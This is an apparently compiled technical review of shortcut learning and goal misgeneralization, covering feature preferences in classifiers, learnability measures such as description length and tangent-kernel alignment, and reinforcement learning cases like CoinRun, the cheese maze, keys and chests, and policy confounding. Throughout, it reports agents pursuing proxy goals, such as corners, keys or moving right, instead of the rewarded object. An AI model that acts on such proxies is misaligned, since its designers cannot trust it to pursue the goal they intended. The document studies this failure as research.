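All three architectures relied on colour by far the most. A feedforward network and a vision transformer scored close to 100% for colour and about 33.3% for every other cue. ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, also relied to some extent on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the set, the networks relied most on scale. Whether colour leads because of the way images encode it is a separate question.

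The result was less one-sided on the face data, a collection of about 33,000 photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two values. The networks tended to prefer ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated. The three cues together also failed to explain how the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training combinations, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were using another, unlabelled cue. The same could happen in a testbed with realistic graphics, where a test that separates only two features would miss a third.

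They explain the order of preference by the geometry of the networks' weights. Every possible setting of the weights has a training loss, and the settings with almost no loss are the solutions. Some solutions follow colour, others shape, and so on. To find solutions for the unpopular cues, the researchers trained ResNet20 on all combinations with labels that only the chosen cue could predict. They then compared the surroundings of the different solutions in three ways:

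- **Flatness.** The loss rose slowly around colour solutions and steeply around orientation solutions. In the face data, it rose slightly more slowly around ethnicity solutions than around age solutions.
- **Basins of attraction.** The researchers moved a solution's weights by a random amount, retrained the network on the ambiguous data, and checked whether it returned to the same cue. Colour solutions came back even after large displacements. With increasing displacement, shape, scale and orientation solutions gradually turned into colour solutions.
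- **Paths.** They joined pairs of solutions by curves along which the training loss stayed near zero. On the way from colour to orientation, the network kept following colour almost to the end.

From this they infer that colour solutions occupy much more of the weight space. However, the networks' preferences don't always match basin size or flatness. ResNet20 preferred scale to shape, although shape had the larger basin. In the face data, the networks preferred gender to age, although the loss surface was steeper around gender solutions. Flatness and basin size are therefore more reliable for predicting the clear favourite than for ranking the remaining cues.

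Scimeca and colleagues trace the abundance of colour solutions to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Earlier theoretical work found that a network with random weights is unlikely to compute a complex function. If K(f) is the complexity of a function f, its probability is at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers approximated it by the size of the smallest ResNet20 variant that could learn a cue's labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation was still out of reach at 273,000. This ranking matches ResNet20's order of preference exactly, which makes it the best of their four measures. But four cues are few, and the bound is only an upper limit, so it allows a simple function to be rare.

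### Speed of learning or number of solutions?

Gradient starvation and the abundance of solutions are different explanations for why training settles on the easier feature. In gradient starvation, the network learns the easier feature first, which removes the signal for learning the other. The abundance explanation is that most weight settings that fit the data use the easier feature, so almost any search would end at one of them. Simple features are probably both faster to learn and used by more of these settings, so a preference for colour fits either explanation.

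The two-weight model can't separate them. Suppose a_c is 1 and we draw pairs of weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, keeping only pairs that give zero error. The shortcut has the larger share in about 68% of these pairs at a scale ratio of 4, and in 55% at a ratio of 1.2. Gradient descent started from random draws from the same distribution produces exactly the same percentages, because it moves the weights straight to the line of perfect solutions and never along it.

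An experiment with a very small nonlinear network could test whether the preference for colour comes from gradient descent or from colour-following weight settings being more common. Researchers could draw weights at random instead of training them, keep the settings that fit the training data, and see which cue the resulting networks follow. If they followed colour as often as ordinarily trained networks do, the abundance of colour-following settings would be enough to explain the preference.

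Another test would give the weights that read one feature a higher learning rate, which changes how fast that feature is learned but not the set of perfect solutions. In the two-weight model, each feature's share then becomes proportional to its learning rate times a_i². At a scale ratio of 4, the result would reverse if the core weight's learning rate were more than 16 times the other weight's. If the feature a real network settled on also depended on the learning rates, speed would have to be part of the explanation.

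None of these studies ran either test, and some of their evidence doesn't separate the two explanations. Scimeca and colleagues measured basins by retraining with gradient descent, and they counted a network as large enough for a cue only if gradient descent learned that cue, so both measures could reflect speed. The evidence for speed is somewhat more direct. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues' proof tracks the weights through the early steps of training, and spectral decoupling got networks to learn a neglected feature by changing the training signal. But its output penalty also changes which solution has the lowest loss, so even that experiment doesn't isolate speed.

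Which feature a network relies on may also depend on batch size, the number of examples used for each update. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* models training examples as players that reinforce either a "shortcut" part of the network or a "core" part. Its theory predicts that updates based on the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while those based on small random batches favour the core feature. In experiments on coloured digits, networks learned colour first and came to rely on the digit later. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

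If the preference came from flatness, we might expect batch size to have the opposite effect. A common view is that the randomness of small batches drives training out of steep regions and into flat ones, and the flat regions in Scimeca and colleagues' images belonged to colour. Repeating their experiment with different batch sizes would therefore help test the flatness explanation. The game-theoretic result may not carry over to a testbed, because it defines the core feature as strictly correct and the shortcut as misleading. When star and corner always coincide, both are correct throughout training, and the theory gives no reason to favour the one the designer intended.

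### A habit that reward corrects

An easy first solution doesn't always last. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning agent that chops trees in a 10 × 10 grid and gets a reward of 1 for each tree. The grid holds up to ten trees, and the chance that a new one appears at each step depends on the number still standing, n:

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log(11)).

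The probability that a new tree appears on each step is about 0.29 with nine trees standing, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop freely when trees are plentiful and hold back when they are scarce. The environment never resets, so the agent must continue from whatever state its earlier actions produced.

At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything. Chopping faster always earns more reward then, so the reward doesn't distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". The agent becomes skilled at chopping, clears the trees from most of its 256 copies of the grid, and then earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the last one to three trees standing, and both the trees and the reward recover. By the end it chops readily only when at least seven trees are standing. The published curves show one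 run, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other seeds.

The agent first learned to chop indiscriminately, which was the easier behaviour, as the speed explanation would predict. This didn't last, because the agent chopped so successfully that it emptied the grid of trees, a situation in which the two goals conflict. Training now included the evidence that had been missing, and the loss of reward was too large to be an occasional exception. The correction also depended on trees growing back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

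In the maze, an agent that heads for the corner finds the star there every time. However good it gets at reaching the corner, it never sees a training level with the star somewhere else, so its mistake never lowers its reward during training. Shah and colleagues observed this when they replicated CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. They trained agents for up to 500,000 updates, and when they moved the coin, the agents typically ran past it to the end.

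## Can relative learnability be measured before the agent is trained?

Researchers have used four quantities that could measure how easy a feature is to learn without reference to the goal an agent ends up with: how accurately a simple classifier can read the feature from an untrained network, how long a network takes to learn the feature alone, how many bits it takes to transmit the feature's labels, and how closely those labels match the patterns a network learns fastest. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, though one study tested the bit count on language models trained by reinforcement learning.

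All four need data in which the two features vary independently. In the training levels of the invented maze, "the star is to the agent's right" and "the corner is to the agent's right" are true of the same pictures, so any score computed from those labels would be equal for both features. The label must also suit the feature. A probe can't use the corner's presence as a label because every picture contains the corner, but it can use the direction from the agent to the corner, which varies.

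### Decodability from an untrained network

In their decoding test, Hermann and Lampinen trained a linear layer on a frozen network's activations to identify an object's shape, texture or colour. Each picture showed a single object at a random position and angle. Each feature had seven possible values, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. In the untrained convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The linear layer decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

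They then trained the networks on images in which two features always went together, so either one was enough to predict the label. One set paired colour with shape and another paired shape with texture. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The weaker feature of a pair sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

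This result concerns what the networks represented, because the measurement after training was again decodability rather than a choice between conflicting cues. The networks probably used colour too, since other networks overwhelmingly followed it when Scimeca and colleagues tested them with conflicting cues.

Another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments did measure how much a network used each feature. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one that required XOR, which is true when exactly one of two values is 1. The hard feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy feature's ranged from 0.5 to 1. After training a multilayer network on 256 examples, they made one feature uninformative and tested how well the network performed using the other.

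When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the hard one. But it already preferred the easy feature at a predictivity of 0.8, when that feature was still less predictive than the hard one. The easy feature was also easier to decode from the untrained network. The network had only 256 examples from which to learn XOR, so the point at which it switched features might change with a larger training set.

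Hermann and Lampinen suggest analysing untrained networks to predict which features a model might use. This requires training only a linear probe, but the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a feature shows in the activations. In the two-weight model, a probe could read the sign of z perfectly from either input at any scale, so both features would score 100%. Yet if one input is four times larger than the other, it supplies 94% of the output after training. Such ties can easily arise in practice. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded a simple linear feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A linear probe may also score near chance on two hard features and so fail to rank them.

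The score also depends on which network and layer the researcher probes. Hermann and Lampinen used a second set of images in which many small copies of one letter formed a large letter. A probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but only about 25% of the time from ResNet-50, where chance was 4.3%. Decodability scores are therefore useful only for comparing features within the same layer of the same network.

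### Time to learn each feature alone

Training a separate network on each feature takes more computation but does detect differences in scale. If the two-weight model had only one input, its error would shrink at a rate proportional to the square of that input's scale. With a scale ratio of 4, the smaller input would therefore take 16 times as long to learn, which matches the 16-to-1 split in the output when the model learns from both inputs together.

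Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, measured how long neural networks took to learn two cues in 30 × 30 pixel black-and-white images. The low-level cue was the distribution of 27 scattered pixels, which were spread evenly in one class, concentrated in the centre in another and in the corner in a third. The high-level cue was the combination of three randomly placed symbols, which also covered 27 pixels, nine per symbol. One class had a plus sign and two crosses, another had two plus signs and a cross, and a third had three plus signs.

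Fully connected networks needed an average of 95.2 epochs (passes through the training data) to converge on the pattern alone and 849.0 to converge on the symbols alone. With both cues present, they converged in 45.8 epochs. After training on both cues, a network with 100 hidden units classified 96.17% of pattern-only images correctly but only 33.26% of symbol-only images, which is chance for three classes. The network relied on the cue that took less time to learn alone, even though networks trained on a single cue were slightly less accurate with the pattern (99.25%) than with the symbols (100%).

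Wolnitza and Dellen also gave 23% of the training images the wrong pattern for their class. Networks of the same size then learned both cues and classified 85.01% of symbol-only images correctly. They converged after about 70 epochs on average, compared with 849 for networks trained on symbols alone. Time to full convergence can therefore greatly overstate how long a network needs to learn to use a feature well. Time to a fixed, moderate accuracy would be a better measure.

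The blank background in the single-cue images is another problem. A network trained on symbols alone classified every symbol-only image correctly but only 67.93% of images that also contained a pattern, so the pattern evidently interfered. A better control would leave the other cue in the image but make it uninformative.

The same control could work in reinforcement learning. A designer would train two agents on the same mazes, with the star on a random square. One agent would receive a reward for touching the star and the other for reaching the top right corner, and the unrewarded goal would have no effect on the episode. The designer would count the environment steps each agent needed to reach a fixed average return on new mazes, and repeat the comparison with several seeds.

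Exploration could distort this comparison. An untrained agent finds its first reward by accident, and a corner is probably farther from a typical starting square than a randomly placed star is. The corner agent might learn slowly because it rarely finds the reward, not because its network has trouble locating the corner. In the original testbed, the star and corner share a square, so the agent finds both equally often. The experimenter should therefore choose starting squares that give both agents the same range of distances to their rewards. This would also make the return threshold equally hard for both agents to reach, since discounting reduces the return for longer paths.

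Both agents also have to learn to get around walls, which could hide a large difference in how long the two features take to learn. Suppose navigation takes 5 million steps to learn, the star another 100,000 and the corner another 400,000. The corner takes four times as long as the star, but the totals differ by only 6%. Starting both agents from a network that can already navigate would make the difference clearer, although the earlier training might itself make one feature easier to learn.

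### Description length

Learning time is measured in updates, but a designer can also count how many labelled examples a network needs before it can predict a feature. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) expresses this in bits. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the 0-or-1 labels of 1,000 images to a receiver who already has the images. Sending the labels directly takes 1 bit each, or 1,000 bits in total. The sender can instead transmit only a first block of labels directly, after which both sides train the same classifier, or probe, on that block. They use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat.

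If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, that label costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. With n₁ labels in the first block, the minimum description length, or MDL, is estimated as

MDL = n₁ − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum covers every later label. A probe that assigns 0.99 to each correct label after seeing 100 examples gives a total of about 113 bits. One that stays at chance until it has seen 500 examples, then does equally well, gives about 507. Both probes end with the same accuracy, so an ordinary probing score would treat the features as equal. *SocioProbe* (2022) also mentions the criticism that ordinary probing depends on the complexity of the probe, and uses description length as a check.

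*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) used description length to study why a language model can represent the relevant feature but rely on a cruder one. Probes can recover who did what to whom from the internal activations of BERT, an early language model, with over 90% accuracy. Yet a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences contain the same words.

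They proposed that a model's choice depends on two quantities. One is the relative extractability of the intended feature t and the proxy s,

MDL(s) / MDL(t),

which is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract. The other is the share of training examples in which the proxy appears without the intended feature. Such examples fill one of the two empty cells in the testbed table; the training data never showed the intended feature without the proxy. When measuring description length, Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's weights change. Their measure is therefore closer to training on one feature alone than to reading a fixed network.

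They first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten symbols. The proxy was the presence of the symbol 2, which had a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. When the intended feature was the presence of the symbol 1, at 0.29 kilobits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples showed the proxy without the intended feature. When the intended feature was whether the first and last symbols matched, at 398 kilobits, the network failed even when a large share of the examples showed the proxy alone.

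That last figure is higher than the 200 kilobits needed to send all 200,000 labels directly, so the probe's predictions were worse than guessing. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on limited data. Above about 200 kilobits, the measure indicates that a feature is very hard to learn but no longer shows how many examples it requires.

Their main test used 20 pairs of features in English sentences, with grammatical correctness as the label. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of proxy-only examples that brought the fine-tuned model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, above 0.99. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. The models needed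 a smaller share of proxy-only examples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the proxy. Relative extractability usually predicted this share better than the description length of either feature alone.

For pairs where the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, T5 learned to use it with no disambiguating examples. In a testbed, such a pair would probably produce no misgeneralization even though the training data allowed it.

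Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not establish a causal relationship. Doing so would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether the model's choice of feature changed. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a later study in which the extractability of gender from language models predicted gender bias in two tasks. That result extends the correlation to a less artificial feature but doesn't establish causation either.

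### Alignment with the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel can give a measure of learning speed without training the network on either feature. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the dot product of two gradients,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where each gradient lists how the network's output f would change if each weight changed slightly. When the product is large and positive, a training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. A feature is therefore easy to learn if inputs with the same label have large positive kernel values and inputs with different labels do not.

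*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* uses this to define availability. If g is a list of a feature's labels, each +1 or −1, for a sample of inputs, and K is the table of kernel values for that sample, then

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in K. The kernel can also be split into patterns of outputs, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. A feature scores highly when its labels line up with the patterns that have large eigenvalues, which are the ones the network learns fastest.

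In the two-weight model, this measure predicts the outcome exactly. If the shortcut and core inputs vary independently in sign and each has a constant magnitude across examples, their alignments are in the ratio a_s² to a_c². Gradient descent divides the output between them in the same ratio when the two inputs always agree. At a scale ratio of 4, the alignments are about 0.998 and 0.062, whereas a linear probe would score 100% on both.

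The evidence from real networks is weaker. The paper compared the alignment of shortcut labels and true labels on 500 random training images, after 1,000 training updates. The shortcut labels had higher average alignment on coloured digits, patched digits, bird photographs and celebrity faces. The gap was 0.098 for coloured digits but only about 0.02 for the others. For the bird photographs, with the usual cross-entropy loss, the reported variation across five runs was 0.045, three times the average gap of 0.015.

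The researchers also chose the shortcut labels for the photographs by inspecting a trained network's predictions. With the birds, for instance, they assigned one label to waterbirds on water and the other to everything else, because that was roughly how the network had classified them. These comparisons therefore show that alignment accompanies a preference the researchers already knew about. A result closer to a prediction comes from photographs of dogs and cats, with fur colour as the shortcut, where pretraining reversed both the order of alignment and the network's preference.

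A clear gap in alignment needn't determine which feature the network ends up using. The largest gap was on coloured digits, where the network relied on colour early in training. It still finished with about 92% accuracy on test images in which colour was uninformative, so it had largely learned the digits. But colour matched the label in only 95% of the training images, so the two features were not equally predictive.

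In another experiment, the measure ranked the features incorrectly. The researchers shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The background had lower alignment than the bird throughout training, yet the network's predictions on test images matched the background more closely. About 78% of the training images showed land birds, so the network first learned to predict "land bird" every time. The true labels agreed with this constant prediction more often than the background labels did, which raised the bird's alignment. Using equal numbers of each label would probably remove this distortion, but the paper did not test that.

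Applying the measure to a maze agent would also require choosing which output to measure, because a policy has one for each possible move. A designer could use the network's score for moving right and label each picture by whether the shortest path to the star begins with that move, then relabel the pictures using the shortest path to the corner. The kernel would describe the untrained network on a fixed set of pictures, but the pictures a real agent sees change as it learns to move.

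### Why a strong representation is not evidence of use

Checking a prediction against the trained agent's activations can be misleading. Even if the corner accounts for most of the variation in them, the agent may not be pursuing the corner. Lampinen and colleagues show why, using networks in which they knew that both features mattered.

They trained a four-layer network to report two features of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new examples. They then measured how much of the variance in its last hidden layer each feature explained,

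R² = 1 − (variance left after predicting activations from the feature) / (total variance).

*Representation biases* reports a share of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one, although the network performed the same kind of final classification on each. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, most noticeably while the network was learning the hard feature.

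The gap arises partly because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can build XOR from different intermediate steps, each leaving a different pattern in the activations, so a regression on the final answer misses some of the relevant activity. The gap disappeared only when Lampinen and colleagues both counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first.

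Common methods of comparing networks can also miss a hard feature that a network has learned. Along the two directions with the most variance, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Hermann and Lampinen had already found that a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. A maze agent could therefore be heading for the star even if its activations mostly reflect the corner.

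Decodability after training can mislead in the same way. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used description length to study language models trained to rely less on biased cues, such as word overlap between sentences, and found that the cues became easier to extract. A conflict test gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses a cue.

### Tests on models trained by reinforcement learning

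*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* partially tests description length outside supervised learning. It fine-tunes GPT-2, an early language model, with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model had to continue a film-review prompt, and a separate classifier rewarded positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature and negative text if it did not.

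In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the proxy was the word "A" at the start of the prompt. Across six tasks, relative extractability ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. When training included no disambiguating prompts, average reward on prompts that contained only one of the two features rose with relative extractability. The researchers calculated description length with an ordinary supervised probe, so they could predict the direction of the effect without running reinforcement learning. However, they designed the task at each end of the range so that one of its features was almost impossible to extract, which probably strengthens the correlation.

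The amount of disambiguating data needed also followed the expected order. For GPT-2 to earn high reward on proxy-only prompts, these had to make up 1% of training prompts at a relative extractability of 0.65, 5% at 0.57 and 50% at 0.19. In the last case, GPT-2 may not have learned the intended feature. Half of the prompts contained only the proxy, a quarter contained both features and a quarter contained neither, so negative text was correct for 75% of them. Reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply in this task, and the paper suggests that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt.

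A similar relationship appeared in a small transformer trained from scratch to produce rising or falling sequences of digits. When the intended feature and the proxy were about equally extractable, the model needed proxy-only prompts in only 10% of its training data to reach a reward above 0.9. When the relative extractability was 0.29, it needed considerably more of these prompts.

These experiments support using description length for models trained on a reward, but they omit much of what a maze agent has to do. The language models' prompts came from a fixed dataset, so their responses didn't affect which prompts came next. The models didn't have to explore to find the reward, and neither feature was a location to reach. The studies of decodability, single-feature learning time and kernel alignment described above tested only classifiers.

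Testing any of these measures on maze agents would require several feature pairs, because a measure with no predictive value would still correctly predict the winning feature in a single pair half the time. Its chance of being right about all of five independent pairs would be only 1 in 32.

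## Why do agents pursue a location or an intermediate item instead of the rewarded object?

The best-known cases of goal misgeneralization come from three experiments by Langosco and colleagues on reinforcement learning agents. In two of them, the agent went to the place where the rewarded object had been during training. In the third, it hoarded an item that was useful only for earning the reward. The researchers didn't measure beforehand which feature was easier to learn, so explanations must rely on the design of the environments and the network, and on later studies of the trained agents.

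### Coins, cheese and keys

All three environments are adapted from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels. The agents saw the screen as an image and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The results were consistent across several seeds.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the conflict test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable spot. The agent still navigated the level competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

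Even an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin as a baseline. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

They then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. By contrast, the classifiers of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues kept relying on a simple feature that was wrong 5% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that the levels where an agent makes mistakes can supply a disproportionate share of its training data. Suppose a normal run takes 50 steps, but a run in which the agent misses the coin continues for 1,000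 steps until time runs out. If the agent misses the coin in 2% of levels, those levels supply 29% of its steps.

The second experiment used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese, an idea Langosco and colleagues credit to Evan Hubinger. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse ignored it and went to that corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version with a simpler maze generator and the cheese in the upper left corner. They also found misgeneralization, so the failure doesn't depend on Procgen's mazes or on which of these two corners is used.

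Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in the upper right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the cheese was no longer always exactly in the corner.

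The third environment is a maze with keys and chests. The agent collects keys by touching them, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right of the screen. This suggests the agent was responding to the sight of a key, whether or not it needed one.

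### Is "move right" just a simple rule?

When the researchers first presented these results in 2021, they suggested that the CoinRun agent's policy was a simple rule for choosing actions, since the agent only had to move as far right as possible. They said the maze agent's policy was simple in the same way. A reader replied that navigating to a corner seems considerably more complex than always moving right. In the 2022 paper, the maze is instead an example of a location proxy.

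A further test in CoinRun supports describing the agent's behaviour as "move right". Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent pursuing the wall would stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. This is good evidence of what the agent does, but it doesn't show that simplicity is the reason.

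In the maze, a fixed preference for up and right would lead the mouse into dead ends. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a pretrained maze network from the same project. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse moved up with a probability of over 80%, which could reflect either a habit of moving up or an attraction to the corner. They therefore built a maze in which the mouse had to choose between going up and going left towards its goal, and it went left with a probability of 96%. The result comes from a single hand-made maze, but it is consistent with the network finding a path rather than repeating a preferred action.

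The number of counterexamples needed also gives little support to the idea that simple action rules are especially persistent. In CoinRun, 2% random levels were enough for a large improvement, whereas the corner-seeking maze agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10%. If simple action rules were especially persistent, the CoinRun agent should have needed more random levels than the maze agents. This comparison is only weak evidence because the two studies used different training set-ups and measures.

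### The actor and critic learned different proxies

PPO trains an actor, which chooses the agent's actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. In these agents, both receive their input from the same convolutional network.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the permeable wall, but the actor moved on through it, away from the position the critic rated most highly. The researchers conclude that the critic's proxy was the wall, while the actor's was moving right.

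The actor and critic probably relied on different features because they had different outputs to learn. Moving right is the correct choice in most situations, so an actor can do well with a strong tendency to go right. A critic has to predict how much reward is still to come, and the sight of the end wall is a reliable sign that the agent has survived and will soon touch the coin. Both features were available from the same shared network and levels, but which one was more useful, and perhaps easier to learn, depended on what each part had to predict.

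This also limits what researchers can infer from value estimates. Someone who looked only at the critic would expect the agent to stop at the wall. The team mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, and these maps highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. But the maps couldn't rule out some influence from the coin, and they didn't describe the actor.

### How the network can represent a location

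The maze network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors everywhere in the image. It has no memory, so each move depends on a single image.

The network can still use position because of its last few layers. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, the network flattens the output of its final convolutional layer into a list and passes it to two fully connected layers. Flattening gives every position in the grid its own weights, so the network can respond differently to the same pattern in the top right and the bottom left. Many image classifiers instead average each detector's output over the whole picture before the final layer, which discards most information about position. Replacing the flattening step with an average might make the corner harder to learn, but none of these studies tried this.

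Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) add in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that convolutional layers pass information only between nearby parts of the image. Halfway through the network, a piece of cheese in the top left can affect only some of the activations. Distant cheese may therefore be harder for the network to use than nearby cheese, even though the mouse can see the whole maze.

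The architecture therefore makes a location proxy possible. But the same network can also detect cheese, so the architecture doesn't explain why the mouse prefers the corner to the cheese.

### Does the agent encounter the proxy more often?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys are less sparse than the reward. The agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest, and it can pick one up without going on to open a chest. Keys earn nothing, so they could only act as rewards indirectly. Once the critic has learned that an agent holding a key will probably open a chest soon, its estimate of future reward rises when the agent picks up a key. PPO reinforces actions that lead to such unexpected rises, so it could frequently reinforce collecting keys.

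This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by varying how often the agent encountered keys. The training levels also gave the agent no reason to stop collecting them. Suppose a level has c chests and the agent has picked up k keys and opened o chests. Another key is useful only if the unopened chests outnumber the keys the agent is holding:

c − o > k − o, which simplifies to c > k.

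In training, the agent can never collect more than half as many keys as there are chests (3 keys for 6 chests, for example), so every key can open a chest. In a test level with 6 keys and 3 chests, the fourth key the agent collects is useless, a situation it never met in training.

An agent that takes every key it sees and opens chests along the way can therefore do very well in training. The intended rule is to collect only as many keys as there are chests to open. Following it requires the agent to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, an extra computation that training never rewards. Density may have helped the agent learn to collect keys, but the simpler rule would have had an advantage even without it.

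### When the agent's behaviour creates the proxy

In CoinRun and the maze, the designer created the correlation between location and reward. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can also create a correlation through its own behaviour, an effect called policy confounding.

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start. It then has to walk to the right and choose the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong goal, and -0.1 for each step. The agent can always see its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

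Once the agent has learned the task, it takes an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. If the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching path with probability p, then the probability that an agent on the upper path saw a green signal is also p. For an agent that moves at random, p is 0.5, so location gives no information about the signal. For a trained agent, p is close to 1. Location, the proxy, therefore becomes more predictive during training, although the environment doesn't change.

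Suau and colleagues describe this in terms of the variables an agent needs to predict its rewards and what happens next. An agent that can take any path needs both the initial signal and its current location, but one that always follows the best policy needs only its location from the first step onwards. They prove that an agent that only has to handle the situations its own policy leads to never needs more variables than one that must handle every situation, and sometimes needs fewer.

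*Breaking Habits* (2025) tested for policy confounding by training agents with PPO and then adding a patch of ice to the middle of the maze. The ice pushed agents from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. Average return over ten trials fell because the displaced agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Agents could have followed these routes in the original maze, but rarely did once trained. The paper cites five other studies with evidence of policy confounding, including some in which agents had learned to rely on timers, their own posture or their previous actions.

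Suau and colleagues distinguish their result from that of Langosco and colleagues, whose proxies were built into the environment. Policy confounding might still have strengthened those proxies. The mouse started in the bottom left of the maze and always found the cheese in or near the top right. As it improved, it would have collected fewer observations from squares far from its route to the cheese. Starting the mouse at random squares while keeping the cheese in the corner would show whether this narrowing contributes to misgeneralization.

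### A mouse that pursued two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks in detail. In its training mazes, which were up to 25 × 25 squares, the cheese was on a random open square in the top right 5 × 5 region. They tested the network on about 5,200 mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the path to the cheese split from the path to the top right corner.

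The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went to the top right, but in some it went to neither. Turner, Mini and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 69.1%, in their earlier post. They had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later concluded that the network's goals were "richer" than a combination of the two.

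Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. A statistical model using all three was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. An increase in any of the three distances made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

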